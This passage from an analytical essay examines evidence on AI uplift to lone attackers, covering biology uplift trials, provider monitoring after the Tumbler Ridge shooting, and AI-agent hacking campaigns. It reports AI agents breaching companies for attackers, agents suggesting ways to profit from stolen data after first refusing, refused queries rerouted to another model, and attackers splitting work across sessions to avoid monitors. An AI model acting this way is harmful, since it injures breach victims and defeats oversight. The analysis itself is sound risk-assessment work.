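| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A customer of a reseller, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafting an entire grant application in about an hour |
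| A collection of animal venoms, and software to optimize them | A researcher in a state-supported program | Work on painkillers and other drugs that could also yield paralyzing agents |
| Redesigning toxins | A researcher in a national program | Progress reports that the user wanted Claude to keep vague |

All five used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and they or their resellers hid this. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It describes the users as working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm.

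Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the cases don't show whether the research was linked to a weapons program. To judge that, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' funding and affiliations, and other evidence that the country has such a program. All the pathogens occur naturally and make people ill, so there are good reasons to study them. Armies, including the American one, also pay for research to protect their troops. Even the hidden connections may only mean that the scientists wanted the best available tool. A provider sees a scientist's questions but very little of the rest of their work and life, whereas a colleague often sees both.

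Anthropic has an interest in concluding that companies should offer powerful biological tools only to users they have verified. But its evidence for the limits of its own monitoring is convincing because it is unflattering. The chikungunya researchers used a platform that served dozens of scientists and sent its traffic through a service that keeps no record of conversations. When Claude refused questions, the platform began sending them to another company's model. The operator returned within days of being banned. The poxvirus account looked like one user but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the report's section on conventional weapons, engineers in Yemen split their work across many sessions so that no single session showed its purpose, much as General Groves had divided the work among the women at Oak Ridge.

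The users in all five biological cases had institutions behind them, and at least some had laboratories. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people, because more careful people hide their intent. A provider may therefore be more likely to notice a threat from an impulsive loner than from a government scientist, and the best-known case so far involved a loner.

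### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been describing gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the chats (Van Dort, 2026, *Closing the Reporting Gap*). TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that some staff asked whether to call the Canadian police, but the company decided the case did not meet its criteria for doing so. OpenAI banned the account. On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the company also found she had opened a second account.

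We can't fairly judge OpenAI's decision not to report her, even in hindsight, without knowing how many other users had written similar things and hurt nobody. But banning her without reporting her was a poor compromise. OpenAI let her know that someone had noticed, didn't alert anyone who could have visited her, and left her free to start again. DNA suppliers that refuse an order without reporting it have the same weakness.

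In response, Canada's minister for AI met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. They reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. OpenAI told the government in an open letter that it had changed its practices.

In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a regulator for social media and AI chatbots. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says the bill would require chatbot services to intervene in crises, with penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the worst offenses. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki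 Sharma says*). In early December a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses, including the law professor Michael Geist (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*), so the bill had not yet imposed any duties.

Intervening in a conversation is also different from reporting it. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, so that companies don't each have to set their own threshold. The United States had no general reporting rule for dangerous biology either. Gounder points out that no American law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request, or to tell anyone about it.

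### Fewer people to ask

AI also reduces the number of people who might notice something wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot how a piece of equipment works doesn't have to ask a colleague, who might wonder why he wants to know.

The arithmetic is the same as for keeping a secret. Suppose a plan requires asking other people 20 questions, and each question has a 3 percent chance of alarming someone enough to report it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. If AI answers 15 of the questions and nobody monitors the AI, people answer only five and the chance falls to 14 percent. To make up the difference, the provider of a hosted model would have to detect and report about 37 percent of such users. These inputs are invented too, but OpenAI did detect the user in the Tumbler Ridge case, which suggests that reporting is harder than detection.

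A provider can do better than this when people tell a chatbot things they would never tell a colleague, as some do. But a careful planner can use an open-weight model, which no provider monitors, for the questions that would give him away, and ask a hosted model the rest. Strict monitoring of hosted models might even encourage this. Monitoring would still catch careless and impulsive people, who are probably most lone attackers, but perhaps not the few who could cause large-scale harm.

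### Privacy

A company can't find the rare dangerous conversation without scanning all the others. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes this objection to section 51 of the Canadian bill. The section would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or talks about self-harm or suicide. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and many would write differently if they thought a stranger might read the conversation.

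Mistakes are another problem. In the invented country above, a rule that sent every alarming remark to the police would give them 50,000 harmless people to investigate, some of whom would be ill, frightened or writing a novel. Heavy fines for missing a real threat would push companies to report too much. A government could also use the same system to find dissidents by changing the list of forbidden subjects.

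One reply is that large AI companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules. OpenAI had found the Tumbler Ridge user and had people read her chats without any new law, so she had already lost her privacy without the public being any better protected. That is a good argument for a clear reporting threshold but a weak one for more scanning. A narrow threshold, such as a specific plan or actual preparations, would also spare most of the 50,000 from being reported.

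Lawmakers can restrict what else companies do with the conversations. A New Jersey bill would limit the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally require companies to delete them within two years, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. These limits need not prevent detection. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack, well within two years. Services that keep no records conflict more with detection, but hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such services, as did the platform that hid the chikungunya research.

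Many American states require therapists to warn people whom a patient seriously threatens, and supporters of a duty to report can also cite this as a precedent. But the economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that making the duty mandatory raised a state's homicide rate by about 5 percent. If that is right, the likely reason is that some patients stopped confiding in therapists, or that therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and a chatbot is not a therapist. Still, it suggests that a reporting rule can lead to fewer warnings overall if people who might have accepted help learn to keep quiet.

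None of these replies covers open-weight models. Monitoring their use would mean monitoring people's own computers, which is far more intrusive than checking a company's customers. Bostrom has described how far monitoring could go if a technology as dangerous as easy nukes ever appeared. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He presents this as a possible last resort with obvious dangers. For the harms one person can cause today, controlling supplies and limiting which models companies release would be much less intrusive.

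## Check whether AI supplies the missing skill: evidence from biology

Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle lacked expertise in bacteria and didn't dare ask outsiders for it. An AI system could have filled that gap only if its advice was right and the members could carry it out. Researchers have tested how well AI can fill this kind of gap for beginners, using harmless biology.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to Luca Righetti's post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). This was a reason to investigate whether AI supplies the missing skill, but a written test of a model doesn't show what a beginner could do with its help.

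### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who are allowed to use AI with similar people who aren't. The participants are usually novices, because the main worry is that AI could replace years of training. The researchers assign them to the two groups at random, since people who choose to use AI may be keener or more able than those who don't. Both groups get the same tasks and amount of time.

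The control group keeps the ordinary internet, since a comparison with people who had no internet would make AI look better than it is.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Every trial therefore assumes that its results carry over to the dangerous task, but someone who manages the harmless version might still fail at the dangerous one. The researchers also have to define success in advance, and the people who judge the work shouldn't know who used AI. Participants always know whether they have AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

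The usual summary is a ratio:

uplift ratio = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. An assessor also needs the two shares themselves, because a rise from one in a million to three in a million gives the same ratio as a rise from 20 to 60 percent.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone got four hours of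 training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use both AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

People in the control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. Software blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

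The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core workflow, which resembles how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used unrelated materials so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

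Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The separate tasks give a fuller picture. These are the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial:

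| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

AI seems to have helped most clearly with growing cells. On average, members of the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, and the group's success rate was 68.8 percent, against 55.3 percent for the control group. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates at least this large in its favor would occur about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent, and was statistically significant.

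That is probably a real benefit, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a test that counted only differences in AI's favor, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. They also tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. Finally, they left out people who dropped out, which loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

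AI users also got further into the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. On that analysis, AI probably helps a little but probably doesn't triple a novice's chances.

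The trial couldn't show much more because so few people succeeded. Its planners had expected 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core workflow. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were in for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8 and 16 percent.

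The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the building, equipment and materials, whereas a lone attacker would have to obtain them himself, and the suppliers discussed above might refuse him. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home, while an attacker might work on his plan every evening for years.

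The five people who finished the core workflow without AI had never done such work before, and they needed only search engines and videos. Most people can't do this in eight weeks, but these five successes are as important as the comparison, because the trial measured the average effect on paid volunteers, and anyone assessing the risk of rare attacks has to consider the most able people with a motive.

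### Novices at a computer

A study published the same month seems to contradict the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with no laboratory work. The problems came in eight sets, or benchmarks. Some were multiple-choice questions about handling viruses or interpreting experiments, and others required participants to write software or design something over several hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with a technical background mostly did one programming task each, either with AI or with the internet alone.

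With AI, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent after adjustment for differences between people and questions. That is roughly a 3.4-fold increase, far larger than any in the Active Site trial. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in probability.

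On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark on which o3 had beaten most experts, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. But the novices without AI also had ample time, and it didn't help them much.

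The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the models averaged 49 percent and the novices with AI averaged 25 percent. Some novices evidently saw a correct answer from the model and rejected it. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but that habit would be risky for someone handling anything dangerous.

AI failed to help on only one benchmark, a long virology problem on which people scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. All the participants had received the scientific paper on which the problem was based, so they didn't have to find the right source. Zhang and colleagues think AI would have helped most with that step. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less certain than the others.

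### Why the two results can both be right

Part of the explanation is that AI helps with knowledge but not with manual skill, which was the bottleneck in the laboratory. That can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a project has two stages, a plan and the practical work. Without AI, 10 percent of novices get the plan right and half of those complete the practical work, so 5 percent succeed. If AI raises the share who get the plan right to 34 percent and half of those still complete the practical work, 17 percent succeed. Making the practical work harder would lower both success rates, but the ratio between them would remain 3.4 as long as the people AI helped were as good at the practical work as the others.

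The Active Site trial probably rules out a ratio that high. So AI probably improved the participants' plans less than it improved the answers in the computer study. There are several likely reasons.

One explanation is that the control group had better help in the laboratory. Basic laboratory techniques are well documented online, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model. Test writers usually look for questions that a quick search won't answer. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, so even perfect advice couldn't have doubled the success rate for that task. The exception in the computer study fits this explanation, because AI stopped helping once everyone had a good source.

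Another reason is that the user has to notice a problem and describe it in the right terms. In a benchmark, an expert has already done this, but a novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not know that they are dying. Two fifths of the AI group in the laboratory never showed a model an image. This may not have mattered much, since participants who uploaded more images, or used AI more in general, did no better at growing cells.

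Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating, so frustration alone doesn't explain the difference. The AI users may have noticed that some of the advice was wrong.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

Researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focus on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable method of joining them before starting any practical work. A computer can do this planning, so AI should have been good at it.

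In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56, or 21 percent, went on to complete the task, which suggests that most people failed because of poor practical skill.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the practical work is 41 percent, about twice the original figure.

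More people failed at the choice (31) than at the practical work after a correct choice (17). The models often recommended the wrong pieces or the wrong method. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and depend less on well-written questions.

The 41 percent is an upper estimate, as they acknowledge. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with the right pieces. And because only the last attempt counts, a participant who started with the right pieces, spoiled the experiment through clumsiness and then tried the wrong ones is recorded as having chosen badly.

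The recount also cannot show that better advice would have produced uplift. That depends on the comparison with the control group, where 18 percent completed the task without AI. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That is 32 percent instead of 16, a clear advantage over the control group. But the core workflow also required them to produce the virus, and only 18 percent of the AI group did so. Unless more of them had also succeeded at producing the virus, no more than 18 percent could have finished all three tasks.

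Still, the recount weakens the 2025 result as evidence that a lack of practical skill will keep novices out, because half of those who asked for materials failed before they reached the steps that require it. If novices fail because they lack practical skill, better models may not help them much, but if they fail because the model gave them wrong information, each improvement in the models removes some of the protection.

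Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model might deter misuse better by giving plausible but wrong answers than by refusing, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Bad advice led some participants in the Active Site trial to spend weeks on plans that could not have worked, even though nobody intended to mislead them. The drawback of giving wrong answers deliberately is that honest scientists sometimes ask the same questions and would be misled too.

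### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some scholars think the trials miss what has mattered most in the past. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, examines why so many weapons programs achieved so little for the money. Her cases include the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs, and Aum Shinrikyo's. She argues that the knowledge needed to make such weapons belongs to people who have worked together, and that much of it is never written down, so it fades when a team breaks up and a new team can't recover it from the files alone. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant received written procedures but still needed specialists from the old site and several years of work.

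On this view, management matters as much as science. A program does well when it is stable and its members can discuss their failures, and secrecy hinders this. Aum, which was secretive and deferred to religious rank, fits this view well.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, that supports Kelly's view, because what is missing is a group of colleagues rather than instructions. An AI system that supplied only instructions would leave most of the problem unsolved.

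SecureBio's reply is that people use "tacit knowledge" for several things, some of which are easy to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate muscle memory from expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually doesn't, and from practices that a group shares. They then rank laboratory skills by how long it takes to learn them:

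| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out why something has failed in a new way | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree that lacking expert judgment is a real obstacle for novices, but not that lacking basic skill is. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, including high school students, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

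These examples show that basic skills are common, but most of the people in them had teachers, which a lone actor trying to avoid attention may not have. The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants anything except safety and how to use AI. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. This supports SecureBio's argument. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed any of the three harder tasks, and the recount suggests that many who failed at DNA assembly lacked judgment about what to do more than they lacked dexterity. That is also what one would expect from Jia and colleagues' ranking.

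Both sides think judgment is hard to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to causing harm with biology takes only foundational skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases include well-funded programs whose staff had far more than foundational skills and still struggled.

The historical programs are an imperfect guide because most had more demanding goals than a lone actor would. Governments wanted weapons they could produce in bulk, store for years and use reliably in a war, while someone who only wanted to hurt many people could accept much less reliable results. But Aum didn't insist on military standards either, and its biological attacks harmed nobody. Researchers can't publicly test how hard the simplest route would be, and they shouldn't describe it, so an assessor without access to classified work has to remain very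 uncertain about its difficulty.

AI is also likely to affect some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Judgment that can be written down is the easiest for a model to supply, because an expert has probably already written it down, perhaps on a forum. Muscle memory still takes practice, though a model that can interpret photographs may shorten that practice, and automated laboratories may make some of it unnecessary. A team's shared habits would be the hardest to replace. A lone actor would still need the team's knowledge, but not the habits its members use to coordinate with each other.

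### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, though Active Site says it is committed to repeating the method. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. After they learned the 2025 results, their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would finish the core workflow in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent in 2030. They made these forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND recount, and they may have overcorrected because their previous forecasts had been too high. A result of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without would have raised their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak.

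Most of the evidence published in 2026 is about people planning on paper or models working alone. Anthropic ran trials of its Claude Mythos Preview model with 33 biologists who had doctorates or similar experience. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The difference suggests that AI helps people who already know the field, not only beginners. An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, and probably doesn't need to be taught how to use a pipette. No published trial has yet measured how much AI helps such people in a laboratory.

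Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known kind of weapon, but could not replace rare experts. The company sells Fable to the public with extra safeguards in biology. Its conclusion is a judgment that may be deliberately cautious, not a measurement of what novices can do. Still, it means that a leading developer no longer relies on novices' lack of skill as the main protection.

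The second half of that judgment, about rare experts, has some independent support. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence that the scientists had at the time, and asked them what experiment to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting the earlier experiments but seldom chose the right next one. They did better with a one-sentence hint, so they had the knowledge but didn't see when to apply it. Seeing when to apply knowledge sounds much like the expert judgment at the bottom of SecureBio's table. The grading is strict, though, because it treats one laboratory's decision as the correct answer, and another good scientist might have decided differently.

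Other new tests are closer to everyday work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. A novice whose cells were dying would want this sort of help. But the computer study showed that people can get much less help from a model than it is able to give, so an assessor couldn't tell from a high score how many novices would succeed. Stephen Turner's review of the field's tests, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is mainly about the gap between what such tests measure and the actual risk.

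More trials would narrow that distance, and the main obstacle is time rather than money. Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, similar to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. But a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while the participants were in the laboratory. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can do for every model.

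METR's post adds that this works only if a company can still act on a result that arrives after release. The developer of a hosted model could respond by tightening its safeguards, but the result would come too late for an open-weight model.

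## Check whether AI supplies the missing workforce: evidence from computer intrusion

If AI can replace a team of helpers anywhere, it should be able to do so in computer intrusion, which means breaking into other people's computers. The work is entirely digital, so an AI agent can both explain it and do it, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out a model's advice by hand. An intruder needs only a computer, an internet connection and access to a model, not uranium, DNA or a laboratory. There are also many real cases to examine, while the biology trials had to use harmless substitutes.

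Large-scale intrusion used to take a team. The ransomware gang Conti, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) takes this as a sign that the gang would have attacked more organizations with more staff. Anthropic also says that two shortages used to limit such attacks, one of skilled operators and the other of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in someone else's software.

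### Three reports in thirteen months

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against 17 organizations in a single month. ThreatDown's *AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* says this would once have required a coordinated crew. Claude scouted the targets, sorted the data and drafted the ransom notes, but the criminal supervised it closely.

The second report, from November 2025, concerned a group that Anthropic believed the Chinese government sponsored. The AI Incident Database reports roughly 30 targets. People chose the targets and set the strategy, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025).

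Some independent researchers didn't believe the agents of the time could do this. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that only a few of the dozens of attempts succeeded, and that Anthropic had published too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. Even if the 80 to 90 percent figure is right, the group couldn't necessarily have managed with a tenth of its staff, because somebody had to build the system that directed the agents, and that may have taken more skill than the intrusions.

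By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that individuals were sustaining campaigns that "even just a year ago" would have required many skilled operators. Its clearest example is a French-speaking political activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026 and attacked European parties, news outlets and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign management platform.

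The other examples are less clearly the work of one person. The Russian espionage campaign had more than one operator, and the criminals were probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated search for software flaws, but Anthropic's own account describes a larger group with two undergraduates among its operators. That changes the number of helpers, though a group that includes students still looks very different from a government agency.

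The comparison with a year earlier is also a judgment. Anthropic doesn't say how many people each campaign would have needed without AI, and its August 2025 report had already described one person attacking 17 organizations. The bigger change since then seems to be that the AI needs less human supervision. In one ShinyHunters case, the intruders collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

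### How typical these cases are

Anthropic says it picked the cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show what most attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or might have. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

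Most of these people used Claude to prepare. About two thirds had it write malicious software. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56, against 47 for the whole sample, but part of this difference arises because the scoring gives extra weight to work inside a network.

Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. We would expect this if AI was making up for what the less skilled users lacked, but the study has no comparison group without AI, so it can't prove this or measure uplift. It also covers only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to score, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

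*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, shows the same pattern in a wider count. It lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have. AI only assisted a person in 197 of these and ran the attack on its own in 25, and the other 67 were in between. AI carried out at least some of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16 percent) and in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026 up to mid-November (45 percent). These are counts of published reports, and journalists may be more likely to cover an attack that an AI ran. Still, most attackers in the database used AI only as an assistant, and the share using it as something closer to a workforce is growing quickly.

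### The amateur

The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates may have been good at computer intrusion before they had AI. We can learn more about people who weren't from a case that the research group OALABS investigated. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker directed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He gave vague instructions, sometimes only a couple of words, and the agents worked out what to do and did it, breaking into at least 14 companies.

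A programmer hired for this might refuse, demand a share of the money or call the police. Claude refused him nine times in all those sessions and Codex once, and he usually got the work done anyway. That is about one refusal per hundred sessions, far fewer than Milgram's experiments would lead us to expect from people.

But the researchers found no sign that he made any money. The agents estimated what the stolen data was worth and, after refusing at first, suggested ways to profit from it. Selling data requires a buyer, and extortion requires a victim who believes the threat and a way to collect the payment without getting caught. Both still involve other people, and he may not have known the right ones. Most of the agents' refusals also came at this stage, because a request to profit from stolen data is hard to pass off as legitimate.

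### One hundred breaches for $5,000

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a larger case that came to light in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had been using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan since September 25. The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100.

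Fagerland estimated that the AI models had cost roughly $5,000. From these rounded figures,

success rate = 100 ÷ 1,200, or about one in twelve

cost per breach = $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

The $50 includes the cost of failed attempts, since each attempt cost only about $4. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours, so the successes add up to about 2,300 hours. That is more than a full-time employee works in a year, and it excludes the time spent on the 1,100 sites where the agents failed. An agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person would, but the hacker clearly could not have done all this by hand in three weeks.

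The low success rate would be a bigger problem with a human team than with AI agents. People who failed eleven times out of twelve, after hours of tedious probing each time, would expect to be paid for the failures and might quit. The failures cost the October hacker a few thousand dollars. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, also thought some of the agents' solutions were beyond an amateur's ability.

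AI agents don't always do better than the person using them. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker whose autonomous attacks failed but whose manual attacks succeeded. The hacker had chosen DeepSeek's model because other companies' safeguards blocked this use. Those safeguards may have contributed to the failure of the autonomous attacks by leaving the hacker with a model that wasn't capable enough.

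### How far this is from large-scale harm

The known losses from the October hacker's break-ins at 100 companies are small. Deere, which makes farm equipment, found no indication that the hacker had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins, an engine maker, was investigating a report about a site run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses confirmed the break-ins. The other victims didn't reply to Reuters, which could not establish how much data the hacker took.

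Suppose large-scale harm starts at $2 billion. To reach that, the October campaign would have had to cost each of its 100 victims $20 million. If the average loss was $100,000, an invented figure that seems high for a product support page, the hacker would need 20,000 breaches. Those would cost $1 million at $50 each, and the agents would have to try 240,000 sites if one attempt in twelve succeeded. An ordinary person acting alone doesn't have $1 million for this, though a successful criminal might, and the price of AI is falling fast. The agents also had to break into each site separately, whereas the self-copying programs of Morris and de Guzman spread without further effort.

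Some other intruders did more damage. Reuters mentions a spree in September 2026 in which AI agents helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. At an assumed cost of $200 a card, which is probably high, the loss would be $120 million. Another criminal whom Anthropic investigated sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. Nobody has reported a death from any of these intrusions.

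But adding up average victims may be the wrong way to look for a catastrophe. The faulty CrowdStrike update cost more than $5 billion because so many organizations depended on one supplier. Anthropic describes intruders who broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and others who reached thousands of organizations through a single supplier. These intruders stole data but didn't shut anything down. Someone who wanted to do the most damage would look for a supplier like these, and we could then infer very little about the harm from the number of breaches. Assessors most need to know how well such suppliers can defend themselves against one person with many agents.

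### What the intruders still depended on

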